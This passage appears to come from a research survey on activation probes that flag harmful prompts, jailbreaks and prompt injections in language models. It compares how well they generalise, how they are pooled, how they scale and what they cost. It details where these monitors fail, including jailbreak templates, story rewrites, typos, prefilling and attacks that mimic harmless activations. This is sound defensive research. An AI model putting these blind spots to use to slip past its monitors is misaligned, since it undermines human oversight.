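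The cleaning step also has a weakness. GPT-4o was instructed to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that look or sound like them, for example "launder money" with "lauder clothes". Some cleaned prompts may therefore be odd enough that a language model still associates them with the original.

Single words also trigger the probes. XSTest, a collection of prompts, includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

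Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly learn instructional phrasing and trigger words, not the meaning of a request. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that probes trained on one harmful dataset and one set of easy harmless prompts rely heavily on these cues. Training on a wider range of data is an obvious remedy to try.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used much broader training data, with about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The harmless prompts include ordinary instructions and emails from the energy company Enron.

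Standard cross-validation splits such a collection into random parts, trains on all but one part and tests on the remaining one. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

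Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds of leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO.

Average accuracy doesn't show how much the results differ between datasets. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. At another token position, recall on HarmBench rose to 65%, but recall on a set of email injections fell from 71% to 29%. The good result on AdvBench also depended partly on similar training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%.

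Cross-validation overstates accuracy on new datasets, partly because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. A probe that recognises an Enron email can label it correctly without judging its content. The source is easy to recognise, as a classifier trained on the same activations identified the dataset 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Single-label datasets explain only part of the gap. On five datasets that contain both labels, accuracy was still 12.5 percentage points lower under LODO than under cross-validation.

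Fomin tried seven standard fixes, and none came close to removing the gap. One was domain-adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for keeping information about the source dataset. It raised the overall LODO result by 0.4 points, but its effects on individual datasets were unstable. Three ways of reweighting the training examples lowered the result by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the classes changed almost nothing. Deleting suspected shortcut features from a sparse probe on a Gemma model gained 0.7 points.

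In the remaining and most informative fix, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source dataset and removed them before training the probe. This lowered the overall result by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02. The drop suggests that the 16 source directions carried more than irrelevant information about the source, since removing only that should have helped or done nothing. Results improved by 21 points on one injection dataset and fell by 34 on another.

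This suggests that the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify harm. Some overlap is expected because many of these datasets are specialised. For example, recognising an attempt to extract a password helps identify both the prompt's source and its intent.

Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting the suspected shortcut features from a sparse probe on Llama barely changed its AUROC, probably because other features carried the same information.

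### A shifted threshold or a lost signal?

Low recall on a new dataset can have different causes. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores above 0, and the scores of harmless and harmful prompts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On familiar data, harmless prompts average −2.5 and harmful ones 2.5, so the probe makes almost no mistakes.

Now suppose that harmful prompts in a new dataset average −0.5. The threshold is half a standard deviation above their average, so the probe catches 31% of them. The AUROC depends on where the harmless prompts are:

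AUROC = Φ((harmful average − harmless average) / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the new harmless prompts still average −2.5, the difference is 2 and the AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. The table compares this case with two others in which the probe also catches 31% of harmful prompts.

| New data | Harmless average | Harmful average | Recall at threshold 0 | AUROC | Recall after resetting the threshold to a 1% false-positive rate |
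|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores shift down | −5.5 | −0.5 | 31% | Above 0.999 | 99.6% |
| Only harmful scores drop | −2.5 | −0.5 | 31% | 0.92 | 37% |
| The signal disappears | −0.5 | −0.5 | 31% | 0.50 | 1% |

A new threshold completely fixes the probe's errors in the first case. In the second, the probe still ranks prompts fairly well, but a new threshold barely helps when the false-positive rate must stay low. In the third, a new threshold doesn't help at all. Recall on harmful prompts is the same in all three cases, so it can't distinguish them.

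Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold but no AUROC, which can only be roughly estimated from their results on harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 7.5% of HarmBench and 5.8% of Dolly, which is consistent with any AUROC from 0.07 to 0.95. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, like those above, the AUROC would be about 0.54, close to guessing, and the probe trained on BeaverTailsEval would get about 0.65. So the signal probably did weaken a great deal in these experiments, and a new threshold alone wouldn't have fixed the probes.

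Training on many datasets seems to preserve more of the ranking. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) held out each of 13 benchmarks in turn and compared its harmful prompts with one shared pool of harmless ones, which gives an AUROC even for datasets with no harmless prompts of their own. Their plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored about 0.81 on HarmBench, well above chance but well below the near-perfect scores that probes get on familiar data. HarmBench therefore resembles the middle row of the table.

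Fomin found evidence of both problems. Across the six datasets with both labels, AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probe ranked examples almost perfectly in some new datasets and poorly in others. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. An operator who kept the default of 0.5 would have lost accuracy even on some datasets where the ranking was good.

These shifts also affect the overall AUROC of 0.912. Fomin calculated it by pooling the scores from all 17 rounds, which ranks harmful prompts from one dataset against harmless prompts from others. If all the scores in one dataset drop, the pooled AUROC falls even though the ranking within that dataset is unchanged.

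Scores can also shift upwards. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the LODO test on Llama-3.1-8B with 29 datasets. Its linear probe caught 43.0% of HarmBench, almost the same as Fomin's figure. The probe wrongly flagged only 0.1% of a set of Python exercises, but 99.6% of APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses tools. One plausible reason is that much of the other tool use in the training data came from injection attacks, which would lead the probe to associate tool use itself with attacks.

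Real users' prompts can cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a linear probe to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% or below but reduced recall. On Vicuna, average recall across 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 77% to 40%.

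With the threshold reset, the probe caught almost none of the prompts from one suffix attack on either Llama-2 or Llama-3, but the reasons seem to differ. On Llama-2, the AUROC for this attack was 0.882, so the probe ranked most attacks above most harmless prompts but scored almost all of them below the strict threshold. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.586, so the probe barely separated attacks from harmless prompts.

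Probes that detect things other than harm can have the same problem. The medical study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tested probes that separate correct answers from wrong ones. It found that rewriting textbook language in another style could shift the scores without changing the ranking, so a threshold chosen for one style didn't suit another.

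### Do probes learn only surface patterns?

If probes learned only vocabulary, a word-counting classifier trained on the same data should do just as well on new prompts. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes this comparison using pairs of requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help, and the other asks for help with legitimate work in similar language. For example, one might ask for help spreading malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation.

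Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes for five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. Two text classifiers, one using words and the other using letter sequences, were trained on the same 200 prompts. The table gives their AUROC on a broad test and on the main set of 70 pairs.

| Classifier | Broad test | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
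| Text classifiers | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 |

On the broad test, the text classifiers score almost as well as the probes, as naive Bayes did for Wang and colleagues. On the matched pairs, the classifiers do little better than guessing, while the probes still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, though much less well than on the broad test. The probes also score the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. These results are good evidence against the claim that probes learn only vocabulary, though the probes may still rely on subtler cues than word and letter sequences.

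The surviving signal was too weak to make useful decisions. At thresholds chosen on the original data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Schwarz then chose a new threshold for each probe using some of the pairs and tested it on others. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%, so part of the problem was how the probes ranked the requests.

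Schwarz also trained logistic regression and two more flexible classifiers on the same data, and these failed in the opposite way. At thresholds chosen on the original data, they blocked 0% to 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz's probes also blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. A probe can therefore handle alarming words well and still fail when a legitimate request is on the same topic as a harmful one.

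### Why easy harmless examples leave room for shortcuts

A probe can learn any rule that separates the two classes in its training data. If every harmful training prompt begins with "How to" and every harmless one asks for a summary, a probe can make no mistakes by detecting "How to", without learning anything about harm. Adding "How to bake bread" to the harmless examples would make that rule misclassify a prompt. Hard negatives like this one therefore matter in training as well as in testing.

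*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed the effect by changing only the training data of probes that detect injections while an AI agent works through a task. In the usual test, seven numbers describing text lengths and the position in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations.

They then added two kinds of hard negative. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table gives medians across six models for the same type of classifier.

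| Share flagged | Usual training data | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes | 95% | 11% |
| Attacks without special formatting | 97% | 96% |

The false alarms fell sharply with almost no loss of detection, so the usual data had allowed the probe to rely on position and formatting. In applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, but the probe flagged only 58% of the attacks without special formatting, compared with 89% for the same classifier trained on the usual data.

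Easy negatives can also hide a probe's failures during testing. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations. With easy negatives from Alpaca, a probe on a Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic. With XSTest's closely matched prompts in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.997 in English but only 0.561 in Amharic. Poor translation may explain part of the Amharic result. But Telugu also fell to 0.791, while Vietnamese, with similar measured translation quality, stayed at 0.981.

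### What would show that a probe detects harm itself?

A high leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) score doesn't show that a probe detects harmfulness, because all the datasets may share a shortcut. If harmful prompts are usually commands and harmless ones usually aren't, a probe can score well on the held-out dataset by detecting commands. For this reason, David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, even though it works on new datasets.

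Changing harm and wording separately, as in the two-by-two table above, would give stronger evidence. The probe's score should fall when a small edit makes a request harmless and stay high when a paraphrase preserves the harm. Both results should hold on topics and datasets absent from training, at a threshold chosen beforehand.

*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) includes several checks for whether probes rely on surface features such as wording and prompt length. Replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC by only 0.7 percentage points, although just 820 of 4,000 items had a suitable rewrite. The probes usually beat a bag-of-words baseline by at least 10 points. But in one test, prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.995, so a high probe score there would be weak evidence that the probe detects harm.

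Probes need to be compared with text-only classifiers on the same training and test data, even when the prompts are carefully matched. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, their AUROC on unseen pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. A word-based classifier trained on matched pairs reached 0.955, so the pairs still contained verbal cues it could learn.

Interventions like Zhao and colleagues' can add a different kind of evidence because they test whether a direction affects the model's own judgement. A probe could still combine such a direction with shortcuts, so it would also need to pass the tests on matched and paraphrased prompts.

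## Which ways of building a probe carry over best to unseen attacks?

Probes that combine evidence from many tokens usually work better on unfamiliar inputs than probes that read only the last one, provided that a long harmless text can't hide a short harmful passage. Appending a short instruction to classify the message, then reading the probe after that instruction, also helps on two of three model families. There is little evidence that either choice stops attackers who adapt to the probe.

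### One token or many

The last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt, but a jailbreak template can remove the harm signal from it. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreak templates.

| Share flagged by the probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
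|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests in templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The signal was still present earlier in the prompt. Doda located the original request inside the template in 279 of the missed jailbreaks, and the same probe flagged all 279 when applied to the activations there. But taking the highest score over all tokens didn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless XSTest question as well as every jailbreak. One likely reason is that the probe was trained only on last-token activations, so its scores at other positions were unreliable.

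Doda got much better results by modelling how activations change over the course of the user's message. One statistical model describes these changes for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, and the detector checks which fits the message better. The detector was trained on the same plain prompts as the probes, yet it caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest questions. Those questions had no templates around them, so the detector might still flag a harmless request inside a role-play story.

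Averaging over all tokens can work less well than reading only the last one. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), using the last token scored 2.1 to 2.6 F1 points higher than averaging on three models. Learned weights can do better than a plain average. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), probes were trained on one safety dataset and tested on another, ToxicChat. Plain pooling got an F1 score of 53, while a probe that learned which tokens and layers to emphasise got 65.

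### How to combine the tokens

Kramár and colleagues compared the main pooling methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using requests for help with cyberattacks:

- Averaging gives every token the same weight.
- A moving average updates a running score at each token, as half the new token's score plus half the old running score. The probe's output is the highest value the running score reaches.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on each token's activation.
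- Multi-max pooling has several scoring directions, or heads. Each head takes its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds up these maxima.
- Windowed attention takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

For example, suppose a probe flags any prompt that scores above 0, and a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful request of ten consecutive tokens that score 8 each, while the rest score −2. Averaging over all tokens gives −1.9 and misses the request, while taking the maximum gives 8 and catches it. But taking the maximum also flags a harmless prompt in which one stray token scores 8 and the rest score −2. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is 8 for the harmful prompt and −1 for the harmless one, so this method classifies both correctly.

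Attention pooling can find a short harmful passage, but it has trouble when the prompt is very long. For one head, the score is

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is token j's activation after a small neural network has transformed it, q sets the token's weight and v sets its score. If q·y is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. Ten of them then hold 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 0.15% in a million-token prompt.

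Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested the probes on attacks hidden in very long collections of code, attacks that unfold over several messages, and two kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the probes' error rates.

| Pooling | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story rewrites missed |
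|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging (linear) | 0.5% | 8% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Moving average (linear) | 13.6% | 75% | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 3% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
| Multi-max | 7.8% | 3% | 0.4% | 31% | 5% | 45% |
| Windowed attention | 1.2% | 11% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |

Windowed attention largely solved the problem of handling long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did about as well, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The moving-average probe missed the fewest multi-turn attacks and story rewrites, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless security conversations, so much of its advantage came from flagging more inputs overall.

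Changing the pooling method helped much less against disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story, windowed attention missed 42% of the rewrites and averaging missed 48%. Gemini didn't use the probe's scores to adjust its rewrites, so an attacker who could test prompts against the probe would probably evade it more often.

A more elaborate way of combining tokens may help only on data that resemble the training data. Alfano and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation from token to token. It located harmful passages in long agent sessions better than attention pooling or a network that scores each token separately, but it had no advantage on short, isolated requests from another benchmark. The team set thresholds for 5% false alarms on its own validation data. On the other benchmark, the recurrent probe then caught 78.7% of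 the harmful requests and attention pooling caught 81.1%, with similar false-alarm rates.

### One layer or all of them

A probe can also combine layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one long vector. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no exchanges from these people. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Every version with fewer layers did worse.

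The training method mattered too. Each label covered a whole exchange, but the probe had to produce a score at every token, including harmless tokens that come before anything harmful. Ordinary training would penalise low scores on those early tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues instead averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens and weighted the penalty at token t by

weight = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

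where zₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Low-scoring tokens then count for little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. Either change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the layer barely helped on new datasets. The two results are compatible because they moved a probe from one layer to another, while the Claude probe used all layers at once and was trained on far more varied data.

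### What to append before reading

A developer can change the input text instead of the probe. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then read the activation at the instruction's last token.

The extra 29 tokens don't change the answer the user gets. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed in a key-value cache. The monitor processes the extra tokens from that stored state, reads the probe, and then restores the state before the model answers.

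David and Fomin tested the method on three model families with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing across 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts. To find out which part of the instruction mattered, they also tried two variants, one that used the meaningless labels "A" and "B" and one that only asked the model to read the message carefully. The table gives the average change compared with appending nothing, in percentage points.

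| Measure | Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| AUROC | Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| AUROC | Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | Read carefully | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | Classify as A or B | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
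| Recall at 1% false positives | Classify as malicious or benign | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

On AUROC, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as the real ones, so the gain seems to come from asking for a classification at all. But at a strict threshold, the real labels were clearly better on Llama and Gemma. For HarmBench prompts on Llama, recall was 24% with nothing appended, 5% with "A" and "B", and 45% with the real labels. Choosing the wording by AUROC alone could therefore make the deployed probe worse.

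The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest, which partly explains why Qwen, whose average AUROC was already 0.94, improved so little. The instruction also helped probes that pool over many tokens, usually by one to two points. But instructions tailored to particular benchmarks carried over badly to other kinds of attack. All the prompts were single chat messages, so the benefit for long agent sessions is unknown.

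In the same experiments, with nothing appended, attention pooling had a higher average AUROC than single-token probes by about 3 points on Llama, 2 on Gemma and less than half a point on Qwen. For a single-token probe on Llama, adding the instruction therefore helped slightly more than switching to attention pooling.

### Ordinary typing errors

Reading activations a few tokens later also protects a probe from typos. In *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues found that a single mistyped letter rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In Llama, the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens.

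A probe that reads the last token of the message is vulnerable to errors near the end. David and colleagues made about three small changes per message, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or a question mark with a full stop. On Llama-3.1-8B, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. A small neural network reading the same token lost as much recall as the linear probe, so the weakness came from relying on that token.

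Adding a 30-token suffix between the message and the probe reduced the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.6. Training on messages with typing errors left a loss of 3.7 points. Probes that pooled over the whole message lost at most 0.5 points, even without a suffix.

The best pooling method depended on where the errors were. When David and colleagues put a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged the outputs of a small neural network lost 16.8 points, while attention and multi-max pooling lost just under 4 points. These tests used familiar datasets, so they isolate the effect of typing errors. On seven unfamiliar datasets without added errors, the suffix raised recall from 38.9% to 47.2%.

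### Reading the prompt or the response

A probe on the prompt can stop a harmful request before the model answers, but some requests become recognisable as harmful only in the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who scatter the pieces of a question across functions in a computer program and ask the model to put them together. The team replaced separate text classifiers for prompts and answers with one that reads the answer together with its prompt. Attackers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. These classifiers were full language models rather than probes, but the reason for reading the prompt and answer together applies to probes too.

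*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) is the most direct comparison of reading the prompt with reading the response, but it can't settle which works better. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave all of the paper's experimental results unsupported. The paper had reported that defences reading the prompt failed against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and that a probe on the response stopped the attack.

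Mitra's theoretical argument, which doesn't depend on those experiments, is that if a defence lets through any activation that resembles harmless ones at a single layer, an attacker can defeat it by making harmful activations resemble harmless ones at that layer. This is almost true by definition. The argument doesn't show that prefilling has this effect, and an attacker could in principle defeat a probe on the response in the same way.

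Alfano and colleagues' probe read both sides of the conversation and caught a larger share of harmful requests than of harmful assistance from the model. In their replay of successful jailbreaks, most alarms came before the answer began, so reading the answer added relatively few detections. Successful attacks still went unflagged for 16 of 88 harmful tasks.

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B. On complete responses, all four pooling methods had an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.982, and plain averaging was the best. The order changed when the probes had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing:

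| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token so far | 62% | 26% of the way through | 14.5% |
| Averaging | 91% | 29% | 8.1% |
| Attention | 82% | 15% | 4.7% |
| Rolling average | 91% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (separate text model) | 95% | 3% | 5.8% |

Thresholds carried over poorly here too. On complete responses, those meant to flag 5% of safe text flagged 10% to 19% of it, depending on the probe.

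### Cost, and combining a probe with a larger classifier

Probes don't have to match a large classifier to be useful, because they can decide which conversations it should check. The average cost of such a two-stage system is

cost = probe cost + f × classifier cost

where f is the share of traffic that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as running the main model, the classifier costs as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%.

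Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared low-compute monitors for bioweapons prompts using the Claude 3 Sonnet family. A moving-average probe performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. A probe read after an appended question about biological harm did about as well as the moving-average probe but needed more compute, roughly 3% by their illustrative estimate. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than even the smallest classifier. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked better than any probe and used an estimated compute of about 4%.

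Using the moving-average probe to screen prompts for the largest classifier cut costs more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. But an attack that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches the classifier, so if 10% of attacks get past the probe, the system misses at least 10%, however good the classifier is. The researchers also didn't test attacks that adapt to their monitors. The prompts they used came from human attackers who had targeted other models and had no access to the probes.

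Kramár and colleagues' two-stage system uses a probe to classify clearly harmful and clearly harmless cases, and sends only uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

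They also had people attack the combined system, which is stronger evidence than replaying old attacks. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The rate for the previous two-stage system, which had no probe, would predict 1.7, so the new system held up about as well with roughly an eighth of the compute. On real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall. The attack results don't show how robust the probe would be without the classifier.

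Even a probe that uses very little compute can slow a service down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same chips as the main model with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own extra chip reduced the loss to 0.6%.

### Which choices have evidence from several models?

| Choice | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Looking beyond the last token for jailbreaks | Llama, Mistral and OLMo |
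| Attention and multi-max pooling on new datasets | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Appending an instruction to classify | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Windowed attention on very long prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Using all layers at once | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Appending a suffix to counter typing errors | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rolling averages on unfinished responses | Qwen2.5-32B |

Two-stage systems have worked on both Claude and Gemini, but with different probes, classifiers and data. Kramár and colleagues also tested their pooling methods on Gemma 2 9B, with tasks such as judging whether a statement is true. On Gemma, plain attention pooling did slightly better than windowed attention, the reverse of the result on Gemini. The change of model may not be the reason, because the Gemma tests also used familiar kinds of text and no jailbreaks.

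## Do probes work better on larger models?

Probes usually detect harm better in larger models when their training and test data come from the same source. On new datasets, they haven't been consistently better in larger models, probably because they can still learn shortcuts.

### An experiment built to measure the effect of size

Ordinary benchmarks are too easy for probes to show much about the effect of model size. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested a probe for a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model on 14 public safety datasets. With only 32 labelled examples, the probe had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on seven of them. Simply counting words gave an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00 across the 14.

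They therefore built six harder datasets, each with up to a million labels, out of minimal pairs. The two examples in a pair share all their text except the words that decide the label. The six tasks are to detect:

- false factual statements
- an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim
- content that violates a given policy clause
- harmful requests
- harmful requests inside jailbreaks
- harmful requests inside prompt injections.

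For the harmful requests, Claude rewrote prompts from 31 public sources as a real person might type them, then wrote a harmless version of each. For example, a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes becomes harmless when "stage money" replaces "twenty pound". The median pair differs by seven words.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models. Seven are Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and the other 13 come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. For each model and task, they trained probes on ten amounts of data, from 32 labels to a million, and tested them on 36,000 new examples.

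They also compared two probe designs. One is a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. The other is the probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues developed for Claude, which reads every layer at every token. The results below are for the all-layer probe unless stated otherwise.

### The two scaling laws

Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. As labels are added, the error settles near a floor that depends on the size of the model:

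E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the floor for a 1B model, and α sets how quickly the floor falls as models grow. The second law gives the error with a limited number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that the probe has yet to close. It equals 1 with no labels and approaches 0 as labels accumulate. Tasks with a larger constant B need more labels. Because D is multiplied by √N, a model ten times larger needs only about a third as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

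For judging whether statements are true, the fit for Qwen2.5 is A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. With 10,000 labels, a 7B model then gives:

floor = 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) ≈ 0.098

share still to cover = 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × √7) ≈ 0.114

error = 0.098 + (0.5 − 0.098) × 0.114 ≈ 0.144

At 72B, the error floor is about 0.059, and the error with 10,000 labels is about 0.076. According to this fit, a probe on the 72B model with 10,000 labels has lower error than a probe on the 7B model with any number of labels.

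The size law describes the overall trend well. With a million labels, the measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5B to 0.056 at 72B, and each doubling of size lowered the fitted floor by about 14%. Individual models can still differ from the trend. The 7B model's measured error was above 0.15 with 10,000 labels and never fell below 0.10, so the worked example underestimates it.

The square root in the second law comes from fitting the data rather than from theory. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent on N for each family, the exponents ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. When they fitted a single exponent to all five families, it was 0.47, and 0.5 fitted equally well.

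The choice of probe also matters less on large models if there are enough labels. With a million labels on the truth task, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's at 0.5B, but less than 0.005 higher at 32B and 72B. With only 32 labels, the last-token probe was better at every size, by as much as 0.28 on the 72B model.

### Plain and disguised harmful requests

Moving to a larger model improves probes much more on plain harmful requests than on disguised ones. The table gives the published fits for Qwen2.5 and the floors they imply.

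| Task | A | α | B | Floor at 7B | Floor at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.054 | 0.412 | 112 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Harmful requests inside jailbreaks | 0.172 | 0.207 | 2,135 | 0.115 | 0.071 |

Doubling model size lowers the floor by 25% for plain requests but by only 13% for requests inside jailbreaks. The jailbreak floor is about five times the plain one at 7B and nearly eight times at 72B.

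The measured label requirements show the same difference. A dash means that a million labels weren't enough.

| Labels needed | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, error of 0.10 | 560,000 | 1,400 | 920 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
| Jailbreaks, error of 0.15 | – | 23,000 | 61,000 | 12,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 |
| Jailbreaks, error of 0.10 | – | – | – | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

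The probe on the 7B model needed more jailbreak labels than the probe on the 3B model to reach an error of 0.15. Comparing only those two would suggest that probes work worse on larger models.

The label law is also less accurate for plain harmful requests than for truth. It predicts an error of about 0.026 for the 7B model with 10,000 labels, but the actual probe needed 19,000 labels to reach 0.05. Adding a constant for how gradually the error falls cuts the law's typical miss across all sizes from 0.040 to 0.012. Some of the remaining miss may come from the labels, because an automatic check flagged the label as doubtful in about 5% of the pairs, and those pairs were kept in the dataset.

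To make the jailbreak dataset, Wu and Wei placed both requests in each pair inside the same wrapper. They took 257 wrappers from two public collections of jailbreak prompts, keeping templates of 200 to 4,000 characters and removing near-duplicates. Four more wrappers are encodings: two letter-substitution ciphers, "leetspeak" (which replaces letters with similar-looking digits), and reversed word order. About a fifth of the examples are encoded. Every example ends with the same refusal, so the reply can't be used to tell the two requests apart.

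Wu and Wei kept each pair of requests entirely in training or entirely in testing, but both sets draw on the same 261 jailbreak wrappers. The results therefore show how well probes detect harm in new requests inside familiar jailbreaks. An attack left out of training would be a harder test, and the scaling laws might be different there.

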